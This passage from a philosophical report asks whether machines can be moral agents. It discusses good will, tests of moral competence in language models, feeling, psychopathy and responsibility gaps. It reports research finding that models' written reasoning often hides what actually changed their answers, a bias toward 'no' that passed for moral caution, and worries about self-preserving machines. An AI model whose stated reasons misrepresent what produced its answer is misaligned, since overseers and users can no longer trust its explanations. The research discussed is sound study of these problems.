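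The point about concepts rules out some desires that happen to lead to right acts. Suppose a man wants to do whatever is printed in a certain book, which happens to contain only good advice. He would act well, but he would obey just as gladly if a misprint made the advice terrible. The right concept depends on which moral theory is true. If utilitarians are right, it is something like happiness, and if Kantians are right, it is something like respect for persons. On either view, someone can have the concept without thinking of it as a moral one. Huck has at least partial good will, since he can want Jim to be free and see him as someone whose wishes matter, even while believing that he is doing wrong.

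A machine with good will would therefore need a suitable concept, such as that of a person's welfare. Recognizing that someone was faring well or badly would have to drive the machine's learning, and not merely because it was a sign of some other reward. The machine would then have to help people because of the desire this learning produced.

The simulated possessor meets the condition about learning but hardly has a concept of welfare. It can estimate its partner's energy, but it has no representation that would apply to loneliness or humiliation. A language model can usually recognise that someone in a story is lonely or humiliated, but that recognition is not what rewards it. Engineers could try to build a system that understands people as well as a language model does and learns from its own estimates of how they are faring. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, such a machine could in principle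 have good will. It might also learn to avoid finding out that people were suffering, as the man with the grieving friend did.

### Reasons of its own

A desire explains an act only if it leads the agent to choose that act. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that some machines choose in this way. The paper begins with the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, in which a program learns to match correct answers. A spam filter that learns from labelled emails doesn't influence which email comes next. A robot that learns a maze by reinforcement affects what it meets next, because turning left takes it to a different corridor, and it learns to turn left because of what follows. Butlin concludes that the robot is an agent with a goal and the spam filter is not.

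Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that reinforcement learners that plan can act for reasons. Two chess programs might both give up a knight. One has learned that this move tends to do well in similar positions. The other predicts that if it gives up the knight, its opponent will have to take it, and checkmate will follow in two moves. This prediction explains the second program's choice, since it would have kept the knight if it had predicted that the opponent could escape. So it makes sense to say that the second program gave up the knight because doing so would lead to checkmate.

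This is a good case for action for reasons in a modest sense, but several philosophers think moral action requires more. According to Gudmunsen, a moral agent must be autonomous and able to respond to moral reasons, and existing machines do not meet both conditions. A machine that gets its moral verdicts from people relies on *moral deference*, like a man who returns a wallet because his wife tells him to and doesn't see why he should. A machine that works from a goal its designers gave it may also be carrying out their decision. But parents also decide much of what their children care about. If that doesn't prevent the children from acting for their own reasons as adults, a critic needs to explain how design differs. One possible difference is that children can come to reject what their parents taught them.

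In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks makes a similar point about reflection. A person can step back from anything she wants and ask whether it would be good. A reinforcement learner with a fixed reward function can work out how much reward an act will bring, but it seems unable to ask whether it should want that reward. Making it uncertain about its reward does not obviously help. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance that it should satisfy people's preferences and a 30% chance that it should protect their health. It could observe people until it was certain that it should satisfy their preferences, but it still could not ask whether doing so was right.

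Huck is a difficult case for the view that acting for moral reasons requires this kind of distance. He steps back from his wish to protect Jim, asks whether it is right and concludes that it is wrong. If he had acted on that conclusion, Jim would have been sent back into slavery. So an agent can perhaps act for a moral reason without reflecting well, or at all. Sparks's objection is stronger against the claim that a machine could make moral judgments, since he is writing about judgment rather than good action in general. Mara, the islander, would need reflection to discover that her approval of slavery was a mistake, and a machine trained on bad rewards would need it to discover its own mistakes.

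### The moral Turing test

If philosophers cannot agree on what acting for moral reasons requires, one response is to look at behavior. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a *moral Turing test*, in which judges talk about morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. The test adapts Alan Turing's proposal that a machine might count as intelligent if judges could not tell its conversation from a person's. The philosopher Julia Haas suggested in *Passing the Moral Turing Test* that designers could draw on reinforcement learning, as in the gridworld modeled on the ultimatum game, to build machines that pass.

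Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a version of the test in 2024. They showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, a language model, without saying that a computer had written any of them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on nearly every measure, including trustworthiness and intelligence. When they learned that a computer had written one evaluation in each pair, they identified the computer's more often than they would have by guessing. The model failed the test, possibly because its answers seemed better than people's.

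A machine can fail this test by being too good, which makes it a strange measure of morality. The test also measures what an agent says rather than its motives. Huck would do badly, because he would tell the judges that he ought to have turned Jim in. The sociopathic soldier might do well if he had read enough, and so might the shopkeeper. Allen and his colleagues knew that the test gives too much weight to what an agent can put into words, and they considered having judges compare actions instead. But judges who saw only what the shopkeeper charged would still think he valued honesty for its own sake.

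### Changes that should matter

Researchers can learn more by changing the details of a case and seeing whether the answer changes. In the 2026 Nature paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A boy who has memorised the multiplication tables up to ten does as well on them as a girl who can multiply, but only the girl is likely to get 13 × 17 right. Similarly, a morally competent model should be more reliable in untested cases.

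Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for competence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce arguments from its training text without following them. The second is that a single case can involve many considerations, moral and otherwise. The third is that people in different cultures reasonably disagree, so a model that serves all of them may need to recognise more than one acceptable answer.

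Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients. Olga will die within weeks without it, but Pavel can safely wait a year, and the transplant would work equally well for either. The hospital asks a model who should get the kidney, and the model outputs "Olga". The table shows some changes a tester could make.

| Change to the case | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
| The question mentions Pavel first | No |
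| The options are labelled A and B instead of 1 and 2 | No |
| Olga supports a different football team | No |
| The question is "Should Olga wait?" instead of "Should Olga get the kidney?" | No, though the answer changes from yes to no |
| Olga's body would reject this kidney | Yes |
| Olga has refused a transplant | Yes |
| Pavel has been on the list for six years longer | Perhaps, since people disagree about how much waiting should count |

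A tester needs both relevant and irrelevant changes. A model that always favoured Olga would never be misled by an irrelevant detail such as a football team, but it would also give her a kidney that would not work. If 90 of 100 changes were irrelevant, the model would still score 90%.

Some of the best tests look like familiar cases but differ in a way that matters. In one of Haas and colleagues' examples, a man donates sperm so that his son and the son's wife can have a child. No relatives have sex or conceive a child together, but a model might still object that this is incest, because the case involves a father, a son's wife and a baby. A competent model should instead raise real questions, such as how the family will feel about a grandfather who is also the biological father.

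### What the tests have found

Some language models have changed their moral verdicts because of how a question was worded, which is a bad reason. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models with people on moral dilemmas, in studies with 285, 474 and 491 human participants. Most of the models, unlike the people, leaned toward answering "no". A model might therefore advise against an act when asked whether to do it, but recommend the same act when asked whether to refrain. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Cheung and colleagues traced these biases to the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. If they are right, some of the models' apparent moral caution was only a bias toward answering "no". They tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may do better.

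In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify what is morally important. They argue that most tests make this too easy because the scenarios already highlight the moral features. They scored each answer on whether it identified the relevant features, weighed them, connected them with moral reasons, reached a coherent judgment and recognised when more information was needed. They compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard scenarios, the models generally did better than ordinary people. When Kilov and colleagues hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

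We would expect this if the models had learned to discuss moral problems better than they had learned to find them. The difference matters in practice because a nurse who asks for help with a rota that leaves a frail patient alone all night may not describe this as a moral problem. But people also miss such problems, and a test that uses ethicists' answers as a standard partly measures agreement with ethicists. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that tests define competence differently and so reach different conclusions about what models can do.

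A tester can assess a model's moral judgments without a human standard by checking whether they are consistent with each other. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to measure competence by structural conditions like this, and concludes that agents built on language models lack what they would need for coherent values. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) examines one such condition, transitivity. If a model puts honesty before loyalty and loyalty before fairness, it should put honesty before fairness. If it puts fairness before honesty, it has no consistent ranking of the three, and its choice may depend on which two the question mentions. But a person could also violate transitivity when different situations make different values important, and a consistent sadist would satisfy it. So coherence may be necessary for some kinds of moral competence, but it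 is not sufficient.

Other researchers grade the reasoning as well as the verdict. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) describes a test with 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts, such as whether the answer mentions a particular person's interests. Models' scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict their scores on this test. Grading the reasoning helps catch a model that reaches the right answer by luck, but only if its written reasoning is what led to the answer.

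A model's stated reasons are often not what produced its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions they gave models. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The questions were not mainly moral, but a model could just as easily recommend Olga because the question named her first and then write an excellent paragraph about the urgency of her case. Evaluators could expose this by swapping the two names, but not by grading the paragraph.

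Even a model that responded correctly to every such change would have shown only that its answers depend on the right considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that if moral competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it. A transplant surgeon with no concern for Olga could make the same choices by applying the hospital's criteria correctly. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, he lacks a desire for her to live, and changing the question would reveal that only if the change gave him something to gain by letting her die.

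## Feeling, stakes and responsibility

The surgeon who gives Olga the kidney without caring whether she lives still knows what pain feels like, and the hospital can hold him to account if he chooses badly. A machine that made the same choice might feel nothing, and it is unclear what holding it to account would involve. A *moral agent* is a being that can itself act rightly or wrongly, and that others can fairly hold to account for what it does. If moral agents must have feelings, or must be answerable in a way that machines are not, then step (6) of the feedback account fails even for a machine that learns exactly as people do.

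### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It complains about the weather but never feels cold. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. She thinks today's algorithms resemble zombies in a limited way, because they feel nothing but help decide who gets a job or goes to jail.

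1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. To do this, it must understand what it is to hurt or benefit someone.
3. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand this.
4. Algorithms feel neither.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

To support (2) and (3), Véliz imagines a woman who asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was its reason for moving if it has never felt pain itself. She doesn't think a moral agent must have felt every kind of pain. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has been hurt in other ways. A machine that had never felt anything would have only "items on a list", perhaps each with a number for its importance. The household robot that gave "I promised" a weight of 4 fits that description.

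In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) rejects (3). Semler discusses a blind woman whose device identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can learn that blue calms people, and even work out why red might suggest anger, so it would be odd to say she has no concept of red. A machine could likewise know that people try to escape pain, that pain changes how they act and that causing it is usually wrong. It would not know how pain feels, but Semler thinks it would know enough to see what it ought to do and why.

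Véliz could reply that the blind woman has had plenty of other experiences, whereas the machine has had none. Semler answers that a little experience helps less than it seems to. Having been sad does not make someone understand depression, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine how it suffers. These examples show that we need not share a particular feeling to take it seriously. But we may take the octopus's pain seriously because we assume it is bad for the octopus in something like the way ours is bad for us. It is less clear whether a being that had never felt anything bad could understand this assumption. Semler accepts that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that a being could have it is partly speculative.

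Feeling might also matter because it moves people to act. A woman who thinks of injuring someone may flinch at the memory of her own injuries. Semler replies that a machine could want others to do well without feeling anything, as the reward theory of desire would allow. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from serving its own interests. But a lack of selfish pleasures would not by itself make the machine care about others, so its designers would still have to supply that concern.

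Premise (4) is less certain than it looks. Véliz admits that she cannot prove it, and adds that she cannot prove rocks feel nothing either. According to *AI and Consciousness*, even experts do not know whether AI systems will soon have rich experiences. Tomasik (2014) argues in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that sentience comes in degrees and that simple reinforcement learners may already have a little. He imagines a robot that gets reward for light, warmth and energy. The reward furthest from its usual level goes out to all the robot's other processes, changes its behavior and enters its memory. If the reward for light is 1 unit above its usual level, warmth 2 below and energy 5 below, the robot attends to energy.

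This roughly fits global workspace theory, which holds that a state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Tomasik thinks the robot is marginally sentient, though he expects most people to disagree. He also warns that a trivial program can pass almost any single test for consciousness and recommends using many tests together.

Gudmunsen argues that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency, because people are good at recognising moral agents even when they do not know whether those agents are conscious. He is thinking mainly of non-humans, since we seem to know that other people are conscious. But a condition can be real even when nobody can check it, just as a perfect forgery is not a Vermeer even if competent experts accept it. Gudmunsen's argument gives us a reason not to rely on consciousness when we decide how to treat a machine, but (3) could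 still be true.

### What psychopathy shows

Some people high in psychopathy are very intelligent and can discuss moral arguments fluently, yet feel little guilt or sympathy. Véliz uses them to show that greater intelligence alone would not make a machine a moral agent. In her view, these people do not appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons and are not full moral agents. But they do feel pain and pleasure, so her example suggests that sentience is not sufficient for moral agency, which she accepts. It leaves open whether sentience is necessary.

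James Blair and colleagues reported in 1997 that prisoners high in psychopathy sweated less than other prisoners when they saw pictures of people in distress. Threatening pictures affected both groups about equally, so the prisoners high in psychopathy could still feel alarm for themselves.

A child who learns little from hurting others could have a fault in either the value the child gives to another child's tears or the child's learning rate. Suppose the tears are normally worth −4 and the learning rate is 0.5. With the learning rule from the start of this report, one hit lowers the value of hitting from 0 to −2.

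| | Reward from the tears | Learning rate | Value of hitting after one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical child | −4 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Child whom tears hardly trouble | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Child who learns little from punishment | −4 | 0.05 | −0.2 |

The last two children would be equally likely to hit again, but we could tell them apart by how they learn from their own misfortunes. The child who is hardly troubled by others' tears should learn to avoid a hot stove as fast as anyone else, but the child with the low learning rate should learn more slowly. Adults high in psychopathy often do badly on tasks where they have to learn which responses lose them points or money, so at least some of them seem to have both faults, as Blair has argued.

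Véliz points to evidence that people high in psychopathy who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous, so part of their deficit may lie in what they feel. But this is only a correlation, and such people are far from numb. A weak response to others' distress also doesn't have to come from a difference in feeling. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents fed a hungry partner only if the partner's needs counted in their own reward, and presumably none of them felt anything.

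In 1995 Blair tested whether offenders high in psychopathy treat harmful acts as breaches of convention, as the feedback account would predict. The offenders in his small group did not distinguish the two kinds of act, but they condemned breaches of convention as if they were moral wrongs, perhaps to seem reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed this incentive by telling 109 prisoners how many acts on a list were moral violations. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners identified the violations.

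This fits Semler's suggestion that people high in psychopathy may simply be bad moral agents, who know what is wrong but do not care enough to avoid it. Semler reports that they are good at working out what someone feels but not at sharing the feeling. A machine that could work out people's feelings might qualify as a moral agent if knowing is enough, but if caring is also necessary, it would need something to make others' feelings matter to it.

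### Something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think that things might matter to a machine if it had a body that could be harmed. Engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose. Man and Damasio propose giving a robot the goal of keeping itself in working order, as animals do when they regulate their temperature or blood sugar. The robot might then have equivalents of feelings, which would inform it of its condition and motivate it to act.

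For this to work, the danger has to affect the machine itself. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests that a low battery or a damaged sensor could serve the same function as hunger or pain, provided that designers build these conditions into how the machine controls its behavior. Merely describing them in text, such as by telling a language model "your battery is at 3%", would not be enough.

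In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried a simple version with a program that learned to recognise handwritten digits. At intervals, the program could "ingest" the current digit. Digits from 5 to 9 raised its learning rate and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. The program estimated its accuracy on recent examples at the new and old rates, and ingested the digit only if the new rate was better.

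To make the task harder, Man and colleagues repeatedly swapped the labels of pairs of digits, so that a 0 might suddenly count as a 9. With no swaps, an ordinary program with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary program fell to near chance, while the self-regulating one kept improving. They did not compare the self-regulating program with standard methods for adjusting the learning rate, so its advantage may come simply from adjusting the rate rather than from having something at stake.

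Man and colleagues say the program is vulnerable to its own mistakes, because misreading a digit could lead it to choose a bad learning rate. In their published pseudocode, however, a digit's effect depends on how the program classifies it. A 9 misread as a 4 lowers the learning rate just as a real 4 would, so the mistake cannot have an unexpected effect, unlike mistaking a poisonous mushroom for a safe one.

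Even a program that could poison itself might have nothing at stake. A blunt saw cuts badly, but that is not bad for the saw. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) applies this kind of objection to robots in general. Living things make and maintain their own parts, whereas people make and assemble a robot's parts. On this view, no number of sensors would give the robot an interest in continuing to exist. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) describes a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as restoring homeostasis when it returns to its charger. Its battery needs charging, but that is no reason to think the Roomba feels hungry.

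The strength of this objection depends on what about life makes feeling possible. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. But *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) reports that he also accepts that robots with bodies could have real, though non-biological, needs for energy and repair. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, a robot that really had to maintain itself might have some of what makes feeling possible.

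A need is different from a feeling. A tomato plant has a stake in getting water because it will die otherwise, but few people think it feels thirsty. Damasio doubts that current machines even have a stake in anything. The Common Reader's *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* quotes him as writing that artificial minds "have nothing to lose". In a passage that Nerdist quotes, he and Man suggest that robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling", which would not require them to feel anything.

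A robot that feared for its own safety would not necessarily care about anyone else's. Man and colleagues recognize the danger in machines that want to preserve themselves, and mention giving them empathy as a possible solution. But a machine with empathy, like the man with the grieving friend, could end its own distress without helping the other person.

### Moral agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined moral agency without reference to feeling. They proposed that an agent needs only to interact with its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside stimulus (which they called autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which it responds (adaptability). If it can also cause moral good or evil, it is a moral agent. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* concludes that such agents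 need not have free will, mental states or responsibility.

Whether something has these properties can depend on how closely we look. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built a machine out of 304 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads that stood for moves. The operator drew a bead to choose a move, added beads after a win and took beads away after a loss. Someone watching only the games sees a player that changes its strategy, while someone watching the operator sees a person following a fixed rule. Floridi and Sanders therefore held that a thing counts as an agent only relative to a level of description, which we choose to suit our purpose.

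Floridi and Sanders called an agent accountable for a harm if it was the source of that harm, and responsible only if it also had the right mental states. People could repair, disconnect or delete an accountable machine without blaming it. This approach has a practical advantage, since a hospital can deal with a harmful program before anyone has settled whether it is conscious.

Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent already implies that we can evaluate it as responsible. The example of bacteria strengthens her objection. A population of bacteria responds to its surroundings, changes without outside prompting and adapts to antibiotics. It also kills people, yet nobody thinks it does wrong. These three properties help us decide which systems need watching, but they do not identify wrongdoers.

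Some functionalists set a higher standard and say that a machine is a moral agent if it behaves like one in every respect, including how it responds to criticism. Véliz doubts that any machine will meet this standard. A designer who wants a machine not to cause suffering may train it not to make people cry, and the machine will then refuse to vaccinate babies. This is a good objection to a machine with a crude reward, but it would not apply to one that behaved like a good person in new situations.

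### Blame as a way of changing people

On a forward-looking theory of responsibility, the point of holding wrongdoers responsible is to improve what they or others do next. Moritz Schlick, a German philosopher, defended this view in *Problems of Ethics* (1930). He thought that asking who is responsible for an act means asking whose motives we should influence to prevent such acts. A thief's great-grandparents helped to cause the theft, but punishing them is impossible and would not change the thief.

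The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar argument in 1961 about a schoolboy who has not done his homework. Blaming the boy may make him work if he is lazy, but it is useless if he finds the work too difficult. So it makes sense to blame him for laziness but not for lack of ability, even if both have causes that he did not choose.

If people are answerable because blame changes what they do, machines can be answerable in the same sense. Suppose a courier, Kasia, and a delivery robot both leave parcels in the rain because it saves time, which is worth +1 to each of them. Each then gets a complaint, which is worth −3, so the total reward is −2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of doing so falls from 1 to −0.5 for both, and both stop leaving parcels in the rain.

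The same theory gives a different answer for a language model with fixed settings. A user can get it to correct itself within a conversation, but the next user will meet the same faults. To prevent them, people would have to blame the developers, who can retrain the model. This is sensible advice about whom to blame, but the theory also implies that the delivery robot would stop being answerable if somebody switched off its learning, even if it left the next parcel in the rain for the same reasons as the last.

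### The roast and the pill

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that forward-looking theories leave out most of what blame is. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he pointed out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you resent it only if he did it out of contempt. Resentment and gratitude respond to the good or ill will that people show us. We do not normally feel them in order to train anyone, and blaming people only for the effect treats them as things to manage.

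Suppose a dog and a fifteen-year-old, Jonas, each take a roast meant for guests, and a scolding stops both from doing it again. The forward-looking theory counts both as responsible, but *¿Pueden ser responsables las máquinas?* (Letras Libres, 2023) notes that people sometimes punish animals without thinking them morally responsible. Jonas's parents also want him to understand that he let the guests down. If he explains that he thought the roast was left over from the day before, they will probably stop blaming him.

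A defender of the forward-looking theory can say that blame works differently on Jonas because he understands reasons. One explanation may also stop him from eating the guests' cake, while the dog may need a separate scolding for that. This important difference would put a machine that could follow explanations closer to Jonas than to the dog.

But suppose a harmless pill would make Jonas just as considerate as a conversation would. If only his future conduct matters, his parents have no reason to prefer the conversation. The defender may answer that the pill would damage their relationship, which is another bad effect. It would, because giving Jonas the pill treats him as something to adjust rather than as someone who owes other people consideration. But then the effects seem to depend on the attitude Strawson described, so they cannot fully explain that attitude.

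Strawson did not think managing people is always wrong. Parents have to manage small children, and gradually come to treat them as people who can answer for themselves. The mother who holds her eighteen-month-old's arm and says "no" is near the beginning of this process. It is hard to say whether a machine could go through a similar one. Semler imagines a zombie that harms someone, then explains why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. Semler thinks this zombie could be morally responsible, but recognises that people who base responsibility on emotions, as Strawson did, may disagree.

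Véliz thinks that punishing a robot would be only for show, since locking it in a cell takes away nothing it values. If so, we might be unable to punish it, but it could still have done wrong, just as a man who was perfectly happy in prison could still be guilty of murder. A machine without feelings could not offer its victims remorse, which many victims want more than they want the offender to suffer.

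### The responsibility gap

If a machine cannot answer for a harm and no person caused it in the usual way, there may be nobody to blame. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody can be held to account, and distinguishes it from cases where several people made mistakes and it is hard to say who was at fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004, arguing that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it, and that the makers of a learning machine cannot fully do either because it keeps changing after they release it.

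The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose bad targets, and the commander did not order this attack. Blaming the aircraft makes no sense if nothing we did to it could count as punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because somebody must be responsible for each death in war.

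One reply is that makers can often predict harm even when they cannot predict a particular accident. If a company sells 10,000 robots and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in a year, it should expect about ten serious injuries a year and cannot claim that nobody could have known. The commander who sends out an aircraft that sometimes bombs the wrong people is in a similar position. Véliz places responsibility on the people who design, commission, use and supervise algorithms, and worries that blaming the machines would excuse these people.

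*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the question of whether a program that rewrites itself could ever free its designer from responsibility. The designer decided to let it rewrite itself, and can be blamed for that decision if the risks were too high. Blaming the machine as well need not reduce the designer's blame, just as we can fully blame both an employee who cheats a customer and the manager who ordered it.

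Sometimes a machine will do harm even though everyone has taken reasonable care. The law can make the company pay anyway, as it often does with the keepers of dangerous animals. If ten injuries a year cost the company €50,000 each, it has a reason to spend up to €500,000 a year on preventing them. This compensates the victims and encourages care, which covers most of the aims of a forward-looking theory. It leaves the victims with no one to resent, as a lightning strike would. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether some harms are too serious to risk unless someone can be blamed for them, as Sparrow thought about war.

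The table shows which writers require each condition discussed so far. They were not all answering the same question. Arpaly and Schroeder, for example, explained when an act deserves praise, while Schlick and Smart explained when it makes sense to blame someone.

| Condition | Who requires it | Who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Right conduct: behaving as a good person would | Functionalists about morality, who require nothing more | Floridi and Sanders, who also count agents that do harm |
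| Right aim: wanting what is good or right for its own sake | Arpaly and Schroeder, for an act to deserve praise | Schlick and Smart; Floridi and Sanders |
| Moral reasons: being able to act on what makes an act right or wrong | Purves and colleagues; Véliz; Semler; Gudmunsen | Floridi and Sanders |
| Feeling: having experienced pleasure and pain | Véliz | Semler; Gudmunsen; Floridi and Sanders |
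| Answerability: being someone whom others can fairly blame | Véliz; Semler; Gudmunsen; Schlick and Smart, if blame can change the agent; Strawson, if the agent can show good or ill will | Floridi and Sanders, who require only that the agent be the source of the act |
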